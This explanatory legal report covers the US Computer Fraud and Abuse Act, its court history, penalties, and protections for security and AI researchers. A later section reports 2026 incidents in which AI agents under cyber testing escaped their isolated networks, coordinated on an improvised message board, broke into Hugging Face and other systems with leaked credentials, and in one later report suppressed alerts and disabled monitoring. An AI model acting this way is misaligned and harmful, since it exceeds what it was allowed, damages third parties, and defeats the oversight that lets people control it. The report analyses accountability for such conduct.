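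David Nosal left Korn/Ferry, an executive search firm, and persuaded employees to download information from its confidential database for his own business. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit threw out the charges based on those downloads, because the employees had permission to open the database and had only broken a policy on its use. Later, after the firm had cancelled the logins of Nosal's former colleagues, they got in with the password of his old assistant, who still worked there. In 2016 the court upheld his conviction on the charges based on that access. Judge Stephen Reinhardt dissented, warning that the ruling could make criminals of people who share passwords with consent. The majority answered that the fraud clause used against Nosal also requires an intent to defraud, but the clause on obtaining information uses the same words about authorization without that requirement.

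Aaron Swartz, an internet activist, allegedly used the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's network to download millions of articles from JSTOR, a subscription library of academic journals. He faced up to fifty years in prison. In January 2013, three months before his trial, he killed himself, so no court decided whether his access was unauthorized. Carmen Ortiz, the chief federal prosecutor in Boston, said afterwards that her office would have recommended six months. The gap between six months and fifty years gave him a strong reason to plead guilty, however good his defence was.

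Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to search a licence-plate database that his department let him use only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. It held that a person exceeds authorized access by entering files or areas that are off limits to him, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. The majority worried that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people who break computer-use policies. The dissenters thought that modern computer habits were a poor guide to what Congress meant in the 1980s.

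The Court described authorization as a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether a contract can be a gate or only a technical barrier such as a password. Lower courts have since disagreed. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held, in a dispute between LinkedIn and the data firm hiQ, that nobody needs authorization to view a public web page, even after the owner tells them in a letter to stop. But in a civil case in Utah, a federal judge ruled that a jury could find someone liable, or convict him in a criminal case, for guessing the addresses of unprotected pages that he believed were meant to be private.

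### Penalties and prosecutions

The penalties rise steeply with the harm, the defendant's state of mind and any earlier CFAA conviction. Berris lists these maximum prison terms:

| Conduct | First offence | After an earlier CFAA conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining national security secrets and passing them on or keeping them | 10 years | 20 years |
| Obtaining information | 1 year, or 5 if aggravated | 10 years |
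| Trespassing in a government computer | 1 year | 10 years |
| Computer fraud | 5 years | 10 years |
| Intentional damage | 1 year, or 10 for special harms; life if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes death | 20 years |
| Reckless damage | 1 year, or 5 for special harms | 20 years |
| Intentional access that causes damage and loss, with no proof of fault about the damage | 1 year | 10 years |
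| Trafficking in passwords | 1 year | 10 years |
| Extortion | 5 years | 10 years |

The three damage offences are an improvement on the law that convicted Morris. Today a person in his position would face a much shorter maximum sentence if prosecutors could prove only that he meant to enter the machines. The clause on obtaining information is cruder. The offence becomes a five-year felony if the information is worth more than $5,000, or if the intruder acts for gain or to further another crime or a tort. Because a tort is enough, this is another way a private dispute can raise a criminal sentence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) also objects that prosecutors can charge one act under overlapping clauses, which it argues adds to the pressure to accept a plea bargain.

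Actual sentences depend heavily on the money lost. In 2025, a judge sentenced Matthew Lane, a student who broke into a school-software company, to four years in prison. The loss accounted for 20 of the 32 points that set the recommended sentencing range on one count.

CFAA prosecutions are rare. The law professor Jonathan Mayer estimated that, as of 2013, prosecutors brought about 100 cases a year and won about 90 convictions. The FBI's complaint centre received 800,944 reports of cybercrime in 2022. Most of those were probably frauds that involved no break-in, and prosecutors can charge many of them as wire fraud. But if even one report in a hundred involved an intrusion, that would be about 8,000 intrusions, or 80 for every prosecution at Mayer's rate. The evidence that certainty of punishment deters better than severity suggests that Congress would have deterred more crime by funding investigators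 than by setting twenty-year maximum sentences.

### How far the law overreached

Mayer's study of cases up to 2012 gives the best measure of overreach. Sgarro reports that, of the study's roughly 130 prosecutions, 57 per cent grew out of an employment or commercial dispute and 49 per cent involved no attempt to get around a technical barrier. That is a small sample, and it predates most of the court rulings that narrowed the law. Civil suits had even less to do with hacking, with 73 per cent of roughly 330 cases arising from business disputes.

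Matwyshyn and Pell counted the civil claims filed in 2018 and found a similar pattern. Most were suits by companies against employees, contractors or competitors, or between business partners. Most of the CFAA claims in those competition cases failed, and in almost all the viable ones the plaintiff had another legal claim available. So the civil right to sue has done little to compensate people who would otherwise have had no remedy, although it helped to widen the scope of the crime.

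These figures measure how far the law drifted from its purpose, not how much harmless conduct it punished. An employee who sells a client list has done something wrong even if he never hacked anything. People who browsed the news at work in breach of policy do not appear in the data, because prosecutors hardly ever charged them.

The effect on lawful behaviour is harder to measure. In a 2016 *Christian Science Monitor* poll of security and privacy experts, 75 per cent said that the CFAA overly restricts necessary security research. This is the opinion of people with a stake in the answer, and nobody can list the studies that researchers decided not to do. There is direct evidence of threats, though. Matwyshyn and Pell cite a researcher who reported in 2017 that the drone maker DJI had left customer data exposed, and received threats instead of the reward he expected. Journalists who reported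 on security holes have received similar threats. Such threats can leave everyone less safe, because an attacker can still use a flaw that a researcher was afraid to report.

### What the critics blame, and the case for the defence

Larkin, then at the conservative Heritage Foundation, saw the CFAA as overcriminalisation because, on the Justice Department's reading, people could commit a crime by breaching a term of service they did not know existed. EFF agrees that the law is vague and wants Congress to limit it to people who break into computers to steal or look at information. Aaron's Law, a 2013 bill named after Swartz, would have been a first step towards that, but it failed, partly because the Justice Department and large technology companies would not support it.

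Simmons, a law professor, blames the problems of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) on the decision to write a technology-specific crime and leave Congress to maintain it. He would ask whether such a law duplicates existing crimes, whether it defines its new concepts clearly, and whether legislators can keep it current. In his view, the CFAA fails all three tests, because much of it repeats the law of fraud, extortion and theft, its key terms lack definitions, and decades of amendments have not kept up with the technology. Simmons would let an expert agency write the detailed rules, with separate versions for civil and criminal cases.

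Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws almost the opposite conclusion. He treats the CFAA as a warning against writing new laws for new technologies, including AI, and would rely on the general law of fraud, contract and injury, which judges develop case by case. He also opposes giving the job to an agency, because agencies depend on the largest companies for technical advice, choose targets for political reasons, and tend to be too cautious. The CFAA is a strong example for his argument, because Congress had a few sensitive machines in mind in the 1980s, but the law's wording came to cover every office worker with a browser.

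Dickinson's argument is weaker at explaining what went wrong. The 1984 law was highly technology-specific, and it did so little that prosecutors used it only once. The trouble started after Congress extended it to nearly every computer and judges then expanded it case by case in commercial lawsuits. Dickinson recommends that case-by-case method, and the courts took twenty years to correct themselves. General law also had a gap in 1984, because theft traditionally meant taking a physical thing, and copying a file leaves the original in place. His advice makes more sense for harms that older law already covers, such as fraud with a cloned voice.

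The strongest defence of the CFAA is that prosecutors have used it against intruders such as a ring that stole more than $100 million in intellectual property from technology companies and the US Army. They also used it against a man extradited from Britain who belonged to the Dark Overlord, a group that stole records and threatened to publish them. Civil suits would have done little in such cases, because serious hackers are often judgment-proof or live abroad. But living abroad can also protect them from prison. The indictment of two Iranians for ransomware attacks on hospitals and cities, which caused over $30 million in losses, could not by itself bring them to court.

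The Justice Department has also asked for more power while accepting some limits. *Department Releases Intake and Charging Policy for Computer Crime Matters*, reposted by the blogger Dissent (2016), called for targeted updates to the statute and announced the release of the department's charging policy. Under that policy, prosecutors should bring CFAA cases only when they serve a substantial federal interest. Court rulings and official restraint did correct the system, but too late for Swartz, and the correction depended on defendants such as Nosal and Van Buren who could keep appealing for years.

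### Security researchers and people who test AI

In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The policy covers researchers who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make such systems safer. It does not protect someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet.

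EFF welcomed the Justice Department's policy against prosecuting good-faith security research, but noted that it is only a promise of restraint. A later attorney general could withdraw it. It does not bind state prosecutors, and all fifty states have their own computer-crime laws. It also does not stop a company from suing or sending a threatening letter, which often ends research before a prosecutor hears of it. The policy covers only access "solely" for good-faith research, which could exclude a researcher who hopes to sell a security product.

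People who test AI systems have an extra problem, because much of what they look for is not a security flaw. A researcher might open an ordinary chatbot account and try to make the chatbot give instructions for a poison, although the terms forbid such attempts. After Van Buren, she has probably committed no federal crime, because the company gave her access and she only used it for a forbidden purpose. A federal judge had already taken a similar view in 2020, when academics wanted to create fake profiles to find out whether job websites discriminate.

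Her position is worse if the company notices and closes her account. If she opens another under a different name, she looks more like Power Ventures, a firm the Ninth Circuit held liable in 2016 for continuing to collect data from Facebook after Facebook told it by letter to stop. Tricking the chatbot into revealing another customer's files would be riskier still, because those files are off limits to her. The 2022 policy might protect her in that case, though, because the chatbot would have a security flaw. The policy is therefore least clear for tests of bias or dangerous advice, where the harm is in what the system says.

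In 2024 a group of AI researchers proposed a safe harbour to cover this gap. They asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who test their systems responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts for it. The promise not to suspend accounts matters just as much, because a suspension ends the research immediately and makes any further access legally dangerous. But a voluntary promise protects researchers only at companies that make it, and companies with something to hide have the least reason to. The company also decides who counts as responsible, unless someone independent does.

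Matwyshyn and Pell would write the protection into the statute as a defence that security researchers can raise in court, which would bind hostile companies and future prosecutors. But a researcher could raise it only after someone had charged her, and the cost of a trial may deter her. The defence would also need wider wording to cover tests for bias or dangerous advice.

### Lessons for drafting

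The parts of the CFAA that describe a harmful act have aged much better than the parts that depend on permission. In 1996 Congress made it a crime to threaten to damage a computer in order to extort money, after hearing about hackers who encrypt a database and sell the key. That clause covers modern ransomware without needing the Supreme Court to interpret it. Matwyshyn and Pell would rebuild the whole statute around whether the defendant impaired the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, whether he meant to, and whether the owner consented. They would add a separate offence for officials like Van Buren who abuse a position of trust. Legislators should still avoid listing particular machines, since the 1984 law did that and was nearly useless.

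Criminal liability should require a guilty mind about the harm. Morris's conviction rested on his intent to enter the computers, although the damage was an accident. Sgarro proposes that Congress raise the intent requirement. Some careless people would then escape prosecution, but their victims could still sue them, and civil claims are better suited to carelessness. A higher requirement would not settle whose state of mind counts when an AI agent breaks into a computer by itself, as happened in 2026.

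*Civil and criminal meanings should be kept apart.* Matwyshyn and Pell would repeal the civil right to sue, which would stop civil rulings from widening the crime but leave victims of real break-ins without a federal claim. Sgarro's proposal seems better because it would remove most of the suits that widened the crime and keep the ones Congress wanted in 1994. He would bar civil claims that arise from a broken contract or business misconduct, and let judges make losing plaintiffs pay the defendant's legal fees.

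*The definition of the offence should exempt good-faith research.* Prosecutors then have to prove that the defendant was not doing such research, and a company's threatening letter loses most of its force. Real intruders may try to claim the exemption too. The US Justice Department's 2022 charging policy suggests a sensible test, which is whether the person avoided harm and used what they found to get the problem fixed.

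## Who answers when an AI agent breaks into a computer?

A person who tells an AI agent to break into a computer commits the same crime as any other hacker. If the agent breaks in on its own, there may be no federal crime, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes only people who intended the access. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations. The FBI had announced no investigation by late September. The most prominent case so far is a civil suit that California filed against OpenAI in November.

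### What the companies disclosed

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an intruder had moved through part of its production systems over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and several credentials, meaning passwords and access keys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole campaign to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not know which model the system used. It had found no tampering with the public models on its site and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

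Five days later OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been running ExploitGym, a test in which models attack software to retrieve a hidden answer. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products. It relied on an isolated network to contain them. The models got out onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

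Nobody had asked the agents to do this, and it did not improve their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a fuller account published in August, reported that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the grader would require more.

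Figures for the size of the attack differ because they measure different things. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated at OpenAI's request and counted roughly 1,200 agents on a message board the agents had improvised. About 700 of them carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The agents also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and four accounts on four other services. In two of those accounts they only read the contents, and they used the other two to store data and relay traffic.

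OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six that were affected, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, Irregular, which left the test environment connected to the internet.

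Meta also blamed a misconfiguration after one of its models reached the internet during a test and hacked another company. Google had made a similar disclosure by late September, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). By then, the targets AI companies had disclosed included government websites.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

Whether anyone is to blame for the Hugging Face intrusion depends largely on what people at OpenAI knew before it happened. The dates below come from OpenAI's August account, except for the 27 June alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

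| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for each other on an internal server and reached the internet | One internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Used the message board to move through OpenAI's network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to the board and let the test continue |
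| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | The security team opened an incident, blocked one known route and removed exposed credentials |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | OpenAI had rebuilt the server and gone back to testing |
| 10–12 July | Found exposed Hugging Face credentials and broke into its servers | Nobody had noticed |
| 19–21 July | Took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters | A new alert led staff to start stopping the tests, link the agents to Hugging Face and tell the public |

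OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. But the on-call staff knew about the board, because they had traced the June alert to it. The company therefore had most of the warning it needed, though perhaps no one person had all of it.

That matters in a criminal case, because recklessness depends on what the defendant knew, and American courts disagree about whether prosecutors can combine what several employees knew. The decision on 27 June is the best evidence of recklessness. The repairs in early July are evidence against it, since people who close a security hole and then resume a test probably believe they have fixed the problem. A civil court deciding a negligence claim would have an easier question, which is whether a careful company would have stopped testing until it understood what its agents were doing.

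### The hacking law, element by element

The most general CFAA offence requires that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorization and obtained information. The agents clearly obtained information, including private test data.

Lack of authorization is also easy to prove. Hugging Face never allowed the agents into its servers, and they got in by using other people's credentials and exploiting software flaws. Even on the Supreme Court's narrow reading in Van Buren, an outsider who enters a private server this way has no authorization. Some of the credentials were already on the public internet, but that did not give anyone the right to use them. The agents also used public websites that store text or take screenshots, which was probably lawful because those sites are open to anyone.

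The access element is harder, because the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that only a person can do the accessing, not an AI agent. The statute counts a corporation as a person, so the one who did the accessing could be OpenAI itself or the engineer who started the test. But courts normally convict a company through an employee who committed the crime on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. An AI agent is not an employee, so the prosecutor still has to find a human employee who committed the crime.

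The criminal case probably fails on intent. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the Justice Department's manual, which requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. When the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, nobody at OpenAI seems to have known they were there. OpenAI connected the agents to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

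The agents left written evidence of what looks like intent. One of them, about to attack Hugging Face with a leaked access key, wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized." That sentence would be strong evidence of intent if a human hacker had written it. But the agent cannot be a defendant, and its reasoning does not show what any employee was thinking.

The same gap exists outside computer crime. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* gives the example of a trading agent that wrongly concludes that spoofing, an illegal trading practice, is legal, and does it on a large scale. No human knowingly broke the law, and the people who failed to catch the error were at worst negligent, which is not enough for a crime of this kind. According to the article, vicarious liability, which makes one party answer for another's acts, is unlikely to fill the gap because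 punishing people on that basis raises due process concerns.

### Is recklessness enough?

One clause of the CFAA does mention recklessness. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, argues that this clause could support a case against an AI company. On this theory, a company may be recklessly disregarding a known risk if it tells a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, deliberately disables the model's safeguards and leaves it even a restricted link to the internet.

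Section 1030(a)(5)(B) applies to a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and thereby "recklessly causes damage". Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must be intentional, which the theory does not establish.

The cases that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same limitation. Robert Morris did not mean his worm to slow thousands of computers, but he wrote it to enter them. In a 2021 case against Porsche, a federal court in Georgia let a CFAA claim proceed over a software update that the company meant to send to a customer's car but that caused unintended damage there. In both cases somebody intended the access and only the damage was unexpected, whereas at OpenAI the access itself was unexpected.

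Whether the agents caused damage would also be open to argument. The statute defines damage as impairment of the integrity or availability of data or systems, and copying a file does not obviously impair either. But Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines and replace credentials, so a prosecutor could argue that the agents had impaired its systems even though the public models were intact.

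Leonard Bailey, former head of the Justice Department's computer-crime cybersecurity unit, rejects this route. "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today," he told Johnson. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Cohen and colleagues are warning clients that a prosecutor might try the argument, while Bailey is judging whether a prosecutor should bring a charge that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Bailey has the stronger argument on the wording of the clause.

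The alert also advises companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, the risks they considered and who approved it, because a company can use a documented risk analysis to rebut a charge of recklessness. This protects a company that acts on its analysis, but if the record shows that staff identified the danger and went ahead without checking the containment, a prosecutor could use it to help prove recklessness.

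### Two arguments for stretching the law

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the OpenAI incident would make them read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession.

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) agrees that a human who knowingly did the same things would have committed a crime. Imagining a human in the AI's place shows how serious the conduct was, but it assumes the missing fact, that a human chose to break in. It would also give a different answer for Anthropic, which had told its models that they had no internet access. An employee told the same thing could honestly have believed that every computer within reach was part of the exercise, and so would have a good defence.

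Asking what a human would have been guilty of poses a practical problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls this the "fictive approach" and warns that judges and jurors may struggle with it, because AI agents can do things that would be very hard for people. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system, another wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. Treating those agents as employees would mean deciding which of several hundred formed the intent.

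Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that the first company whose model broke into a computer could honestly plead ignorance. After a second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju thinks, the companies know what their models can do, so another intrusion would be at least a knowing one.

Kajunju's argument overstates what the companies know. The Justice Department's standard requires knowing that a model is inside a particular company's server today, not just that it might break out during some test. A car maker knows that some of its cars will kill people, but that does not make it guilty of murder. Kajunju's point is much stronger as an argument about recklessness and negligence. After July 2026, no frontier laboratory can plausibly call such an escape unforeseeable, and any that fails to check the containment when it tests hacking-capable models will have trouble persuading a jury that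 it took reasonable care.

### What federal enforcers say they will do

On 2 June 2026, before any of this came to light, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the attorney general to prioritise CFAA enforcement against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The order's examples include people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully and then use it for a criminal purpose.

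Cohen and colleagues think that under the order, companies that test agents with reduced safeguards may face a risk of criminal and civil liability that did not exist a few months earlier. The order can make a prosecution more likely, but a president cannot remove an element of a crime. The order's wording also describes someone who uses an agent as a tool, which fits a ransomware gang much better than a laboratory whose test went wrong.

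The FBI's director, Kash Patel, made the same distinction. At a congressional hearing in September he said that the bureau should pursue people who create models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act", but could not punish people who lawfully built something that a criminal then altered. That is reasonable for stolen or modified models, but nobody had altered OpenAI's. If the FBI applies Patel's test as he stated it, none of the four companies meets it. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, was less specific and promised to investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law.

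It makes sense for federal prosecutors to hold back where nobody intended the crime. But for now, that means the threat of prosecution gives an AI company very little reason to contain its test models better, and any pressure to do so has to come from elsewhere.

### Why the victims may not sue

Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims might sue under the CFAA on a theory of recklessness or foreseeability. But the CFAA allows suits only for violations of the statute itself, so a victim would still have to show that somebody intended the access. The statute also excludes claims for negligent software design. The company would certainly raise this exclusion, though a victim could answer that its complaint concerns a badly run test rather than a badly designed product.

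Ordinary negligence law does not require proof of intent, but courts in many states are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses, and Hugging Face's main loss was probably the cost of investigating and cleaning up. The owners of the four smaller accounts may have lost too little to justify a lawyer's fee.

Victims may also prefer not to sue. Hugging Face has worked with OpenAI on the investigation, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face's team special access to its security models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI. Working together may be sensible for Hugging Face, but it doesn't protect people whose data is on the servers of the next company attacked. A public authority can act for them whether or not the first victim wants to sue.

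### The states against OpenAI

On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter that the company might have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. They told OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to preserve eleven categories of evidence, including the models' notes and internal complaints about safeguards.

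The letter also asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it showed it could run them safely. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so a long halt could expose the public to models whose abilities nobody had measured. Asking OpenAI to prove its containment first is reasonable if somebody can say what proof would be enough, but the letter sets no standard for that.

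California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served subpoenas on OpenAI and, on 16 November, sued two of its entities, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, in San Francisco Superior Court. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted messages.

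The suit's first main claim is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair and unlawful business practices, by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about safety. The second is that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, an old category of legal wrong that covers conduct endangering the community.

Neither claim requires the state to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to hack Hugging Face, so the state can focus on what OpenAI promised and how it ran its tests. In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). It also relies on later events, including OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026,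 *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The nuisance claim is less conventional than the deception claim. Because the July intrusion is over, the state has to persuade the court that OpenAI's practices still endanger the public. The October report about disabled monitoring supports that argument. For the deception claim, the state must identify specific promises that turned out to be untrue, and general assurances about taking safety seriously may be too vague.

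Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money that people and organisations lost, and give up its profits from those practices. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counts each of 80 incidents, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is too little to change how OpenAI runs its tests. If it counts each of the 17,000 events that Hugging Face recorded, each would owe $42.5 million. The profits are also hard to determine, because OpenAI never sold the prototype that led the attack. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models would therefore probably have more effect than the money.

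OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It points to the reports it has published, the organisations it has notified and the safeguards it has strengthened. The claim that the problem is common partly works against OpenAI, because a careful laboratory should expect a common problem. But it does support the complaint of selective treatment, and if other companies used similar containment, it also suggests that OpenAI's was normal for the industry. Courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they can find that the whole industry was careless.

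For the independent report it cites, OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the break-in but not the sightings in May, the alert in June or the response on 5 July, which matter most for deciding whether OpenAI had been warned. The public depends on OpenAI's own account of those earlier events, and California's fight over the subpoenas is largely an attempt to get more information about them. No court had ruled on the claims by early December.

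Suing companies over incidents they disclose can give them a reason to look less hard for others, and victims may not notice the intrusions themselves. Hugging Face caught its intruder, but two of the three organisations in the Anthropic incidents learned of the intrusions only because Anthropic went looking. California could make companies less reluctant to look by seeking higher penalties for withheld information than for incidents that OpenAI reported promptly, in line with the economic argument for discounts on self-reporting.

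### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Congress could also close the gap in the criminal law. In early October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The bill is separate from the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July and also linked to the Hugging Face incident.

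Hawley's bill, as he described it in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Those are presumably the CFAA's existing penalties, which are up to five years in prison for a first offence of reckless damage.

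Suppose a developer sells an office agent even though its own tests show that the agent looks for other people's passwords whenever it gets stuck. The agent then breaks into a supplier's network. The developer designed the agent recklessly, but a customer who didn't know about the tests has done nothing wrong. Now suppose the developer fixed the fault and warned customers never to switch off a certain control. A customer who ignores the warning and switches the control off to save time has deployed the agent recklessly. The current CFAA would probably not cover the reckless developer or the reckless customer, because neither meant the agent to get into the supplier's computers.

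A recklessness test depends on whether somebody ignored a serious danger, so it avoids the CFAA's reliance on permission. Hawley spoke of products that crash a hospital emergency room or shut down a bank, harms clearly different from breaking a website's terms.

The bill seems likely to repeat another of the CFAA's faults, because it attaches civil and criminal liability to the same conduct. Suppose a retailer bans bots, then sues a customer whose shopping agent kept logging in. If a sympathetic judge calls that reckless deployment, a prosecutor could cite the ruling against the next customer, as prosecutors have done with civil rulings under the CFAA. Congress could prevent this by limiting the crime to serious harm and leaving lesser losses to civil claims.

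"Reckless design" could also be as open to interpretation as "without authorization", because there is no settled standard for containing a model that can find unknown software flaws. After an intrusion, a jury would have to decide what a responsible laboratory should have done beforehand. Laws like the CFAA are also supposed to be neutral between technologies, and Bailey thinks it is unclear whether rewriting one to cover agents would help.

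To learn how dangerous a model is, safety testers have to run it with some safeguards off, as OpenAI was doing. The Justice Department's 2022 policy on security research protects testers who design their work to avoid harm. A similar exemption for AI safety tests would protect a laboratory that checked that its test was isolated and stopped at the first sign of escape, but OpenAI would have to explain why its staff let the test continue after 27 June.

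A recklessness test also leaves out simple carelessness, which may be the more common cause. Anthropic's incidents began with a misunderstanding between two companies, and unless somebody knew that the internet connection was open, neither was reckless. Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, under which Anthropic would pay for the harm regardless of fault. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The traditional rule is stricter, since the owner pays for injuries even if he locked the cage.

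Strict liability suits this kind of accident fairly well. The laboratories know far more than their victims about what the models can do, and they can pay for an intrusion of the kind seen so far. Courts would also not have to define perfect containment. The weak point is detection, because a company that owes compensation for every incident it finds has a reason not to look. Strict liability would need to include a duty to search test records and report the findings. Hawley's bill, as he described it, would not impose strict liability on careful or merely careless developers, so the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered would still have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

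## Should AI laws threaten developers with prison?

Prison is a sensible threat against AI developers who lie to a regulator or knowingly defy an order to stop. It makes much less sense against developers who merely fail to prevent a disaster, because prosecutors would have to prove that somebody foresaw it. No state law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, threatens prison so far. Several bills in Congress would, but they differ widely in what conduct they would criminalize.

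### What the bills would punish

The longest prison sentence is in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would permanently ban building or deploying systems that outperform human thinking in "most domains or tasks" and systems that could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power. The bill would also halt work on any system trained with 10^25 or more computing operations until a new federal department has its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

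The Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* applies the penalties to any person or entity that "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban or the pause. People face "not more than 20 years in prison", which the summary compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies face "the corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The summary doesn't specify what state of mind is required. The word "attempts" partly addresses this, because American courts generally require intent for an attempted crime, but it remains unclear whether an engineer who miscounts and accidentally lets a training run exceed the limit could be punished.

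An earlier U.S. proposal, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, was much narrower. Mitt Romney and four other senators wanted an office in the Commerce Department to review models trained with more than 10^26 operations before their release. If the office found "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, it could prohibit the release. The developer could ask for a second review and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Under Section 9, anyone who "knowingly deployed" a prohibited model could face up to ten years in prison. Breaking any other requirement carried a civil fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill expired with that Congress, two weeks after its introduction.

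Its criminal clause required a decision about a particular model before anyone could commit the crime, which made the offence clear. But the clause covered only deployment, which meant giving outsiders access to a model. OpenAI never released the research prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face, so the clause would not have applied even if the office had known about the prototype and wanted to stop it.

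The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers models that companies keep in-house. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June 2026. That draft included civil penalties and whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. In July they turned its section on frontier models into the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), which dropped the whistleblower protections and added a prison term.

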